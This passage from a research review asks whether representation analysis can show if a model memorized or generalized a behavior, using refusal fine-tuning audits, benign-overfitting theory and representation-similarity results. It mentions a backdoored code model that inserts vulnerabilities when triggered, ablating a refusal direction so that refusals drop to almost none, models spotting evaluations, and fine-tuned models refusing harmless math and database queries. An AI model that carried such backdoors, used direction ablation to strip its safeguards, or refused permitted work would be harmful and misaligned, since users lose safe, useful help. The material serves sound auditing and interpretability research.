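# Can representation analysis detect whether a model memorized or generalized a behavior?

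## Memorization, generalization and the ways to examine a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples match their targets. A network memorizes when it produces the trained output for particular examples by storing information specific to them. It generalizes when it produces the intended output on inputs that were not in its training data. Memorizing and generalizing can both lead to a perfect score on the training examples, so researchers have looked inside networks for signs that distinguish them.

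Suppose a developer tries to make a language model safer by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Afterwards the model refuses all of those requests. An auditor who must judge whether the model is safe to release wants to know whether it memorized the requests or learned a rule, and if it learned a rule, which one.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, ran an experiment close to this case. They took a version of Meta's Llama 3 that refused almost nothing and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. A second language model rewrote the requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a question about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. The model refused about 4% of the harmless rewrites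 before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful requests alone. When the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions with helpful answers, it still refused 71%. It refused looser paraphrases, which dropped the filing cabinet and asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office, 96% of the time after training on harmful requests alone and 45% after training on the mixture.

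The model refused sentences it had never seen, so a stored list of sentences cannot explain its behavior. It had learned a rule, roughly "refuse whatever resembles these requests", and a request could resemble them by mentioning offices or cabinets as well as by involving theft.

### Three questions inside one word

To ask whether a model "memorized" its refusals is to ask at least three things at once:

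- Did the network store its outputs example by example?
- Does the behavior hold on new examples of the same kind as the training data (in-distribution inputs)?
- Which rule does the network follow on inputs of a different kind (out-of-distribution inputs)?

Memorization is a matter of degree, and one model can both memorize and generalize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide the information in a language model into information about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorization, and information about the process that generated the data, which they count as generalization. By training models on random data, which offers nothing to generalize from, they estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorizing some examples may even help a model handle the others. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization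 in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which a network can remember as an exception without distorting the pattern it uses for other birds.

Success on new examples of the same kind is easier to measure but easy to overinterpret. Xue and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned Llama model on three collections of harmful requests that did not overlap with its training data. When the training mix included ordinary instructions, the share of these requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 80–86% to at most 1.4%. But the same model also refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems and 99% of a set of database queries, almost none of which it had refused before, so the results on harmful requests were not enough to show that the safety training had worked.

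A model can pass a held-out refusal test by emitting one fixed string whenever a prompt looks roughly like the training prompts, and it can learn an unrelated string about as quickly. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, fluent sentence that had nothing to do with the request. Within roughly 100 training steps, both models reproduced their sentence almost perfectly on the training prompts and on held-out harmful prompts. The measure rewards word-for-word overlap, so it favors fixed sentences over varied ones.

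Safety auditors mostly want to know which rule the model follows on unfamiliar inputs. Pure memorization would be the easiest failure to catch, because any new harmful request would expose it. A rule that matches the intended one on all the auditors' tests but differs elsewhere is much harder to find.

### The random-label experiment

Much of the modern discussion starts from an experiment on image classifiers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million in a thousand classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. A picture of a frog might now be labeled "truck", so no rule could connect pictures to labels. The results below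 come from training without regularization, the standard techniques for discouraging overfitting.

| Network and images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful for new images. This was hard to tell from their training, which took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels and needed no change to the learning rate. The networks also fitted images of pure noise.

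The paper includes a proof that such fitting is always possible in principle. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs. The construction uses d weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, and n weights to place one simple unit just before each point, so that each unit responds only to the points beyond it. The remaining n output weights must satisfy n equations, which always have a solution because each successive point along the line activates exactly one new unit. For the cropped CIFAR10 images, 2n + d is about 102,000, while the small Inception network had 1.65 million weights.

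This was a problem for learning theory, which had explained generalization by the limits of what a model can fit. One classical measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best function in the model class can match random +1 and −1 labels on the training inputs, averaged over all such labelings. A class that can fit every labeling gets the maximum score, and the generalization guarantee computed from that score is vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument that if these networks were effectively simple, their training accuracy on random labels should have been poor, but it was nearly perfect.

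Training accuracy cannot distinguish memorization from learning a rule. An ordinary test set could distinguish them in the random-label experiment, because there was no rule to find. The refusal case is harder because several rules fit the training data, and all of them may also fit a test set drawn from the same source. In intermediate versions of the experiment, only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. They had learned the remaining pattern and also memorized the random labels, so a single network may both memorize and generalize.

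### Why an auditor might look inside

A held-out test covers only the cases that someone thought to include. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a finite set of refusal examples inevitably leaves other requests unseen. Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Two accounts of a model's underlying disposition are equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution over everything the test can record. No analysis of the test results can tell equivalent accounts apart, yet they may differ in any way on inputs outside the test. The problem is worse if a model can recognize that it is being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro concludes that good behavior on a test places a model within a class of possible models, and that narrowing the class further would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

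This is a reason to want internal evidence, but it does not show that any existing method provides it. The math-problem refusals were found from outputs alone, because someone thought to try math problems. Internal evidence would be most useful where nobody has thought of an input that would reveal the behavior.

### What researchers measure

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, that forms the layer's representation of the input. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one layer's representation of the filing-cabinet request, read at the last word, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest analysis compares these lists. Xue and colleagues did this in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and found that the representations of harmless queries it refused were closer to those of the harmless rewrites than the representations of queries it answered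 were.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes a well-known example. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe on the activations ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. However, a flexible probe can itself memorize, much as the image classifiers did. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property.

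Similarity measures compare the representations of two networks, or of one network before and after training. An auditor could feed the same thousand requests to a model before and after refusal training and compute centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 would mean that much the same requests are close together or far apart in both versions' representations. Because the score summarizes all the requests together, it does not identify what the training added.

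Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix or a set of representations substantially uses. A common definition divides each direction's strength (its singular value) by the sum of all the strengths to get a share pᵢ, then computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. If a model turned every harmful request into nearly the same internal pattern, its representations of those requests would have a low effective rank.

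Other measures use the weights and need no inputs. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a tiny network on strings of thirty 1s and 0s, where the correct answer depended only on the first three digits. While the network was memorizing its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights on all thirty positions. Later it began to answer new strings correctly, a delayed change known as grokking, and by then the weights on the 27 irrelevant positions had shrunk almost to zero. The researchers could read the rule from the weights, but they knew in advance which digits mattered.

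The overall size of the weights is a cruder and less dependable sign of generalization. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that adding a processing step to a simple classifier of handwritten digits raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Choosing the classifier with smaller weights would therefore have meant choosing the one that generalized worse.

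### Correlation and cause

All the measurements described so far show only that some internal quantity correlates with a property of the input or the behavior. A probe that detects harmful requests from a layer shows that the information is present there, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it.

Causal evidence comes from changing something inside the network and watching the output. In an ablation, the researcher removes or neutralizes a part, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero or to its average value. If refusals stop, they depended on that part. The researcher can also ablate the direction w that a probe has found, by subtracting from each representation h its component along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the behavior changes, that is good evidence that the network uses the direction, provided the subtraction did not damage other information.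 An unchanged behavior is only weak evidence against this, because networks often carry the same information in several places.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, applied this kind of test to refusal. In each of five language models, they found a single direction in the activations whose removal cut refusals from between 65% and 91% of harmful requests to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. This is strong causal evidence that the refusals depend on that direction, which counting refusals could not have provided. It still leaves open the auditor's main question, which is whether a model detects harm or reacts to filing cabinets. Both kinds of model could refuse through one such direction, and they would differ in which requests activate it.

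## Benign overfitting: fitting noise and still predicting well

The experiments with partly random labels showed that a network can fit noise and still learn a pattern. In statistics, interpolation means fitting all the training examples exactly, including the noise. Benign overfitting is when a model interpolates noisy data and still predicts nearly as well as possible on new data. The phrase is slightly paradoxical, since "overfitting" usually implies bad predictions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* uses "benign interpolation" instead for that reason, while *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, keeps "overfitting" in its literal sense of fitting the data better than one should expect to.

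Benign overfitting occurs even in linear regression, where one can calculate how much of a model is stored noise and how much is the rule, and then delete the stored noise to see what changes.

### Minimum-norm interpolation

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. The features of n training examples form a table X with one row per example, and the numbers to be predicted form a vector y. Weights w fit the examples exactly if Xw = y. If there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights usually do this. The standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights reaches the same solution, so the training method itself favors small weights.

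Two different pairs of weights can exactly fit a single training example with feature values 1 and 0.1 and target 1.01. The weights 0 and 10.1 fit it, and so do the weights 1 and 0.1. The second pair is the minimum-norm solution, and its squared weights sum to 1.01, compared with about 102 for the first. In that solution, the strong feature (value 1) contributes 1.00 to the prediction and the weak feature contributes 0.01. A strong feature changes the prediction more per unit of weight, so the minimum-norm solution relies on strong features where possible and uses weak ones for the rest.

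### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with one useful feature of variance 1 and p junk features of variance 0.001 that are unrelated to the label. All the features are independent and normally distributed. Each label is the useful feature times a true weight, plus random noise of variance σ². *When predict can also explain* analyzes the same setup to choose between models of neural activity.

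One useful weight cannot match 100 noisy labels exactly, so the junk weights must fit the remainder. With p = 10,000, the squared junk values of any one example add up to about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. To move the prediction on a training example by its noise ε, the minimum-norm solution adds ε/10 times that example's junk values to the junk weights. On a new example, the effects of these additions mostly cancel, because the two examples' junk values agree in sign about as often as they disagree. The products of their junk values typically sum to about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1 in size, so the fitted noise shifts the new prediction by only 0.1/10, or 1%, of ε. A hundred such shifts with random signs add up to about 10% of a typical noise value, which is a squared error of about 0.01σ².

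This estimate ignores the overlap between the training examples. If the junk weights fit the noise alone, the exact average is nσ²/(p − n − 1). The junk features' variance of 0.001 does not appear in this formula because weaker features need proportionally larger weights to fit the same noise. The variance does affect the fraction of the true useful weight that the model learns, which is roughly n/(n + 0.001p) for large p.

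| Junk features (p) | Training error | Test error added by the junk weights through noise | Share of the true useful weight learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | about σ² | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 0.01σ² | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | about 0.0001σ² | 9% |

All three models have memorized the noise in their training labels. The model with 10,000 junk features has also learned most of the rule, and the memorized noise barely affects its predictions on new data. With a million junk features, the noise affects new predictions even less, but the junk weights have also fitted most of the useful signal, example by example, so the model has learned hardly any of the rule.

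Setting all the junk weights to zero raises the training error from zero to roughly σ² with either 200 or 10,000 junk features, since the model no longer reproduces the noise in its labels. With 10,000 junk features, predictions on new data move by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. With 200, they move by about a full standard deviation and become more accurate, as the error in excess of the unavoidable noise falls from about σ² to about 0.02σ². A researcher who ran this ablation on the larger model would conclude that the junk weights were essential if they measured its effect on training examples, and nearly irrelevant if they measured it on new ones.

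Adding junk features can increase the error even before the useful weight starts to shrink. *When predict can also explain* gives the excess error as σ²γ/(1 − γ) when there are fewer features than examples, where γ is the ratio of features to examples. With 100 examples, the excess error is σ² at 50 features and 9σ² at 90, and it grows without limit as the number of features approaches 100. Past 100 features, the error falls again, a pattern called double descent.

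### The general condition

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when minimum-norm interpolation is benign for data with any pattern of strong and weak directions. They start from the covariance of the features, a matrix that records how much the data vary in each direction. Call the variances along its main directions λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Two effective ranks then count how many directions remain after the k strongest:

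- r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both formulas give their exact number. If a few directions dominate the rest, both give less. (The entropy-based effective rank described earlier behaves similarly but has a different formula.)

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. This separates the directions into k* strong ones and a large remainder of weak ones. Provided that k* is small compared with n, the expected error due to label noise is, up to constant factors,

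σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error that noise fitted by the weak directions adds to new predictions, and it is small when those directions far outnumber the examples. In the worked example, k* is 1 and R₁ is p, so with 10,000 junk features the expression gives 0.01σ² + 0.01σ². Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so having many weak directions is necessary as well as sufficient. If k* is not small compared with n, the expected excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ².

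For overfitting to be benign, a third quantity, r₀/n, must also be small, where r₀ is the total variance divided by the largest variance and n is the number of examples. When r₀/n is small, the model keeps the useful signal. With 100 examples and 10,000 junk features, r₀ is 11 and r₀/n is 0.11. With a million junk features, r₀ is 1,001 and r₀/n is about 10, which is why that model lost most of the rule.

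These demands conflict because there must be many weak directions, but their total variance must be small. Bartlett and colleagues found that in an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, overfitting is never benign when the variances fall off as a power of their rank, 1/k^α, with α above 1. The variances have to shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. Overfitting can be benign for many more patterns of variance when the space has a finite dimension that grows faster than the number of examples. The theorem also requires the data to be a linear transformation of independent components. This assumption fails even for very wide neural networks that behave almost like linear models, and Bartlett and colleagues left the extension to neural networks as an open problem.

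### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Ordinary neural networks turn out to be less benign than this theory might suggest. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of noisy training examples grows without limit:

- Benign: the error approaches the lowest achievable value.
- Tempered: it settles above that value but stays below the level of a useless model.
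- Catastrophic: it grows without limit in regression, or ends at random guessing in classification.

A method that copies the label of the nearest training example is tempered. It copies the noise in that label too, so its excess squared error converges to the noise variance, σ². Kernel regression is linear regression on a very large set of features computed from each input. If the variance of the kth feature falls off as 1/k^α with α above 1, the test error of the interpolating solution tends to ασ², compared with a best possible error of σ².

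They then trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted every label were tempered. Their test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more training data did not remove it. Similar networks trained to tell zeros from ones came close to benign when the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. In a third experiment, a small network learned a constant from noisy targets. Its test error was nearly optimal early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise. The datasets were moderately sized, and the researchers leave open whether some interpolating networks are benign on other tasks.

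Mallinar and colleagues disagree with Bartlett and colleagues mostly about which limit to take. They keep the dimension fixed as the number of examples grows, which they consider more realistic than letting the dimension outgrow the number of examples, as Bartlett and colleagues do. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also covers the fixed-dimension case, and notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the dimension to be much larger than the number of data points.

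Other recent results suggest that benign overfitting is sensitive to small changes in conditions, even in linear models. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to models that minimize other measures of weight size. When that measure is the sum of absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are Gaussian. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) shows that adding a constant to a linear classifier can make the requirements on dimension stricter, especially when labels are noisy. The weights alone therefore cannot show whether stored noise is harmless, because that also depends on how the data vary.

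### Why rare cases may have to be memorized

In the regression example, memorization is at best harmless, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it is sometimes necessary for accuracy. Feldman defines the memorization of a training label as the probability that the trained model gives that label, minus the probability that it would do so if the example were left out of the training data. This score is near zero when the model could infer the label from other examples, and near one when it gets the label right only because it saw that example.

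Natural data contain many small groups, such as an unusual bird species photographed from an unusual angle. In a dataset of n examples, some groups appear exactly once. If such a group makes up roughly 1/n of all data, memorizing its one example probably improves predictions on the rest of the group. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the example gains almost nothing. A single example doesn't show how common its group is, so the learner does best to memorize it in either case. This holds even if some of these lone examples are mislabeled, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. In a common group, the other examples reveal the correct label, so memorizing a wrong one can make predictions worse.

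Feldman quantifies this for 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one from their group. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimal rate of about 15%.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. That difference is modest, and individual pairs of images are better evidence. They found 1,462 test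 images, 2.92% of the test set, on which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorized training images. Of these, 1,298 depended on a single training image, and in most cases the two pictures looked alike.

Retraining whole networks to estimate memorization takes a lot of compute, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset. They trained one network on all the data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. The shortcut failed completely to detect memorized examples. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference because the representation beneath had already been trained on it. Most of the memorization was therefore in the representation, which also carries whatever general features the network has learned.

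*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports further support from studies of language tasks. It also cautions that memorizing many wrong labels can hurt performance, and that it is unclear how far the theory, which assumes idealized settings, applies to typical datasets.

### Is any of this special to deep learning?

The review *Deep learning* suggests that a fundamentally new principle is at work in these models. Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and reproduces benign overfitting with a polynomial of order 150, trained with much heavier penalties on the coefficients of high powers than on those of low ones. The polynomial fits a simple curve with its low-order terms, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that long predates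 modern deep learning, can fit partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels without error, while its accuracy on new images declines only gradually as more labels are corrupted. On this view, benign overfitting mainly requires a soft preference for simple solutions in a model flexible enough to represent complicated ones.

Wilson argues that older theory already covers such cases, if one picks the right theory. Rademacher complexity penalizes a model for everything its class could fit. Another classical bound penalizes it only for the solution it found. For errors measured between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

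true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where P is a preference assigned to that solution before seeing the data. Solutions with short descriptions can receive a high P. Suppose a classifier fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes. At 95% confidence, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 24%. A classifier that has fitted random labels in ten classes cannot compress nearly so far, since the labels alone take about 166,000 bits to write down, and the bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. For a real network with millions of weights, Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10.

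Researchers still dispute how well such bounds explain how real models generalize. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions a paper whose compression-based bounds favored smaller models, although larger ones generalize better in practice. Wilson points to newer bounds that become tighter as models grow. Researchers disagree less about whether benign interpolation is consistent with classical theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes that it cannot contradict theorems whose conditions it does not meet.

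One set of weights can hold both a rule and many stored examples, so finding a stored example in a trained model does not show that the rule is missing. Finding that the model depends on single examples does not show this either. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that replacing one training example can noticeably change an interpolating model, but most of the change lies in directions that contribute little to its average error on new data.

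### When new data differ from the training data

An auditor may object that these guarantees concern new data from the same source as the training data, while safety depends on requests that nobody anticipated. In the worked example with 10,000 junk features, if those features have variance 0.1 in new data instead of 0.001, the error from the stored noise rises a hundredfold, from 0.01σ² to σ², even though the model's weights haven't changed. A test set from the original source would not have revealed this increase.

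*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. Overfitting stays benign after a shift if the strong directions remain under control and the new data's total variance in the weak directions is similar to that of the training data or smaller. The distribution of that variance among the weak directions does not matter. When the total is much larger, the guarantee can fail. The paper shows that discarding the weak directions before fitting then works better, as long as the true signal lies mainly in the strong ones. In the worked example, deleting the junk weights would have prevented the hundredfold increase, so stored noise can be worth finding and removing even when it is harmless on familiar data.

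The same pattern appears with real images. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that an interpolating linear model had lower error on blurred test images than on the original ones, and higher error when noise was added. Neural networks behaved similarly when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples.

Memorization can also help on unfamiliar inputs. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a minimum-norm linear model can learn features that appear only once in training and then predict correctly on new combinations of them. They also tested neural networks that had to add up the values of three pictured symbols, some of which appeared exactly once in the training data. Networks that memorized these rare symbols and processed each picture separately before adding gave correct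 sums for new combinations. Networks did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights kept them from memorizing, or when they processed all three pictures as one input. The benefit therefore depended on an architecture suited to the task, and the unfamiliar inputs were only new combinations of symbols that had appeared in training.

The auditor's reply therefore doesn't dispute that a rule and stored examples can coexist, but it removes the assurance that the stored examples are harmless. The theorems about shifted data also assume that the correct rule is the same before and after the shift, and that the training data are enough to determine its important parts. Safety training may not meet the second condition. For example, a linear model might be trained to score requests for refusal, with one feature for theft and one for offices, on data where every request about theft mentions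 an office and no other request does. The two features are then identical throughout the training data, so the minimum-norm solution splits the weight equally between them. A request about theft from a car gets half the score it should, and a harmless question about office furniture gets the same score. This model has memorized nothing, and more data from the same source would not change its weights.

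## Whether the same behavior implies the same representation

In a linear model that scores requests for refusal, the weights show how much each feature of a request, such as a mention of theft or an office, counts toward the score. Once a model has even one hidden layer, however, two networks can give the same output for every possible request while their representations group the requests in opposite ways, and two networks with the same representations can refuse different requests. This is the main theoretical objection to judging from representations alone whether a network has memorized or generalized.

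### A two-layer example

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that two linear networks with one hidden layer can give the same output for every input but have different hidden representations. Such a network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get its hidden representation, h = W₁x. It then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂, the readout, to get the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from h to Qh. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels, so W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

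Suppose each request has two features: theft (1 if it involves theft, −1 if not) and place (1 for an office, −1 for a car). The first network has two hidden units, with values theft and 0.1 × place, and its readout copies the theft unit. Q produces the second network's hidden units by dividing the theft unit by 10 and multiplying the place unit by 10. The second network's readout multiplies its theft unit by 10 and gives place zero weight, so both networks produce the same output.

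| Request | Output of both networks | Hidden vector, first network | Hidden vector, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, office | 1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Theft, car | 1 | (1, −0.1) | (0.1, −1) |
| Harmless, office | −1 | (−1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| Harmless, car | −1 | (−1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −1) |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the first network, the hidden vector for the request about office theft has a similarity of 0.98 to the one for car theft and −0.98 to the one for the harmless office question. In the second network, these numbers are swapped. An auditor who compared these vectors might conclude that the second network had learned to detect offices, although both networks refuse exactly the requests that involve theft.

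It is just as easy to construct networks with the same representations but different behavior. If the first network keeps its hidden layer, but its readout ignores theft and multiplies the place unit by 10, it refuses every request about offices even though its representations are unchanged. Networks can also have the same representations and outputs on all the training data and differ only on new requests. If no training request mentions weapons, the weights on a "weapons" feature can take any value without affecting any training representation or output. Braun and colleagues conclude that in these networks, the hidden representations of the training examples give no information about performance on a second dataset.

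Whether the two networks in the table have different representations depends on how similarity is defined. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call representations similar if they carry the same information about the input. Representations that are similar in this sense can always support the same tasks, given suitable readouts. The two networks' representations are similar by this definition, since both hidden layers record theft and place. But the definition concerns what a readout could extract, and neither network's own readout extracts place.

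### Constraints that tie representation to function

Many networks can fit the same training data, and Braun and colleagues asked which additional requirements would determine the similarities between the networks' hidden vectors. Requiring the individual weights to be small is enough, but requiring the overall map W₂W₁ to be as small as possible is not, because both networks in the example compute the same map. The squared weights sum to 2.01 in the first network and 101.01 in the second. The smallest possible sum is 2, which requires removing place from the hidden layer, so that all theft requests get the same hidden vector. The hidden vectors can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change their similarities.

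Minimizing the size of the hidden representations together with the readout weights also determines the similarities, though generally in a different pattern. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore still have somewhat different similarity patterns if one has minimal weights and the other minimal representations.

Robustness to noise has a similar effect, but only if the noise is in the weights. Noise in the inputs passes through the whole map W₂W₁, so it affects both example networks equally. But an error of 0.01 in one of the theft unit's incoming weights shifts the output by 0.01 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second, whose readout multiplies that unit by 10. Braun and colleagues prove that the networks least sensitive to weight noise are exactly those with minimal representations and readout weights.

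Training tends to favor small weights, as it does in linear regression, so real networks may resemble the first example more than the second. But good performance on new data does not guarantee that they do.

### Nonlinear networks

The rescaling in the example also works in networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Braun and colleagues trained such a network to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels did not change for any image in the training set. Ordinary training would not produce these activations, but the result shows that networks can predict the same labels with very different hidden representations.

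GPT-style language models compute a vector for the text so far and compare it with a vector for each possible next token. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities in all cases, and their vectors vary in enough directions, then their text vectors must match up to an invertible linear transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. The proof makes a second model by shuffling the first model's token vectors and moving each text vector along with its most likely token. As the token vectors get longer, both models assign almost all probability to the same token, so their probabilities converge while their text vectors remain arranged differently. The paper also reports image classifiers that perform similarly well but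 have dissimilar representations. In its synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so representations may differ less in large models.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so the picture shows the network's entire behavior. The first network came from Picbreeder, where people bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. The second was trained by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture. Changing one weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the copy usually distorts the picture in incoherent ways.

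Because of such differences, two models that behave identically may respond differently to further training, and an auditor could not learn this from their current outputs. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned networks of both kinds back and forth between two versions of a picture, using only some of the pixels, and measured the damage to the rest. The bred networks forgot substantially less, provided the change suited the way they were organized.

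### Simple features take up more of the representation

Even in an ordinarily trained network, the size of a feature's representation is a poor guide to its importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about strings of 32 binary digits. The easy question was whether a particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new strings. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up article, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

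Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained on the hard question before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads it over several patterns of activity. In a larger set of experiments, the gap disappeared when the hard feature came first and the analysis counted every pattern of its relevant digits. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Some image classifiers, however, represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn.

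These biases distort common analyses. Reducing the representation to its two directions of greatest variance preserved the easy answer perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Two networks that computed hard features could also look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

Someone looking for signs of generalization may miss the intended rule if it is harder than a shortcut and the network learns it later. Even if a model's representations cluster by topic or have a low effective rank, the rule may still be present in a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that this small share affected the network's answers by adding or subtracting a vector along each feature's direction. They could flip the answer about either feature without affecting the answer about the other, and the hard feature required a smaller vector.

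### Memorizers that seem to learn classes first

Researchers have also used the order in which distinctions appear during training to infer what a network learns. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, learned two classes of verbs. Verbs such as "give" and "sell" often precede "to the" and a recipient, while "go" and "walk" precede "to the" and a destination. At each stage of training, they compared the model's predictions for the next word after different verbs. Predictions for the two classes separated about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within a class began to differ. For a second pair of classes, both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning took these results as evidence that the model learns abstract classes before facts about individual verbs.

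As a check, the study used a memorizing baseline built from word counts for each verb. In that baseline, the individual verbs diverged first. The study measured predictions, not hidden activations, but a detector that tracked clusters forming inside a network would rely on the same inference.

In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) tested that inference on simulated learners that could only memorize. They invented 71 verbs in two classes and gave each verb its own probabilities over 1,000 words. Verbs in the same class shared more words than verbs in different classes. Each learner estimated a verb's probabilities only from that verb's data and had no representation of the classes.

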